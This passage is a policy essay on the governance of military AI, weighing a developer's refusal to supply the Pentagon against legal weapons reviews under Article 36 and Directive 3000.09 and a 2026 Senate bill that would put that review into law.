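The objection about accountability is strong against a power to stop the government, but a supplier that refuses usually doesn't have that power. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic, so elected officials still decided what the military would do, and Anthropic decided only whether to take part. This reply weakens as a company becomes harder to replace. If only one developer had a model that could spot the drones in time, that developer could in practice decide the matter for the whole country by refusing.

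The fear of falling behind an adversary also has less force when only one company refuses, because its refusal is unlikely to give China a lasting lead if the Pentagon can replace it within months. A joint refusal by all the leading developers might give China such a lead, but it would also be the only kind of refusal with much chance of preventing the use.

Senator Ruben Gallego has made a good case for caution to protect soldiers. Gallego (2026) warned Hegseth in a letter that weakening the rules on autonomous weapons could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Allies might then stop American forces from using their bases or airspace, and an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system to bring this about. So a refusal can protect soldiers if the model is unreliable, but Gallego's argument doesn't support a board that refuses a reliable model because the board opposes the war.

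Elected officials are also hard to hold accountable for what they keep secret, such as most terms of the Pentagon's May contracts. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) treats the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits as a clear sign that it is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards itself. That may be right, but a private board would not make the Pentagon more accountable to voters. Congress could, by demanding to see the contracts. It could also give a review board its power by statute, as it did with IRBs in 1974, so that the board would answer to Congress.

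### Legal review of new weapons

Armed forces already review their own weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. The state conducts the review itself and does not have to publish the result. In Britain, where many of the DeepMind staff work, military lawyers conduct the reviews for the defence ministry.

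The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of new weapons since 1974, three years before the treaty. In these reviews, lawyers for the armed services ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can aim it at military targets without hitting civilians indiscriminately.

If a government's lawyers find that a weapon is illegal in all circumstances, their finding should stop it, because the state may not lawfully use it. They can also approve a weapon for some uses only. But they work for the government that wants the weapon, and they approve a lawful weapon even if the war is unwise. It is also unclear whether a general reasoning model counts as a weapon or a "method of warfare", particularly if it only gives officers a list to consider.

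### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, requires a further review of autonomous weapons. The current public version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines these as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Three officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before troops use it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research.

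The officials must check, among other things, that commanders can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, that the design accounts for risks to people who are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. A new version needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets have changed substantially. This rule would suit AI models well because developers update them often.

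If the officials do not approve a weapon, the directive's flow chart ends with "Do not develop or field the system." A refusal binds the engineers and the military services, but the deputy defence secretary can waive the whole review for urgent military need. Any of the reviewing officials may request the waiver, so one who wanted the weapon could try to bypass colleagues who did not want it. Everyone involved works for the government, including the working group that advises the reviewers. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, has one of the votes in the review before development.

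The review has little public record. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a Pentagon spokesperson who said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, argues that the review was so demanding that no defence organisation had tried to pass it. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that the 2023 version, which set out a clearer procedure, was meant to give project managers a green light.

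The headquarters' model would probably fall outside the review, because the directive does not apply to cyber capabilities or to systems that are not weapons. Even if the model counted as part of a weapon, that weapon would be "semi-autonomous" and would not need the senior officials' approval if it only engaged targets an operator had selected. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would bring the directive to bear on software like Maven, where most of the work on language models is happening.

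### The directive in late 2026

Trump's June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive, and required it to review the new version every year. The Pentagon does not appear to have published an update by early December. It is also under pressure to field autonomous weapons quickly. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that a new command for drones and robots is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The defence secretary, to whom the reviewers report, wants that command to succeed.

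In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the existing review into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop a system, and that the system record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would also have to record failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, the only use it rules out categorically.

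If the bill passes, the Pentagon will no longer be able to abolish the review by rewriting its own directive. But government officials will still conduct the review, and they will need good evidence about whether a system works. The draft assigns testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.
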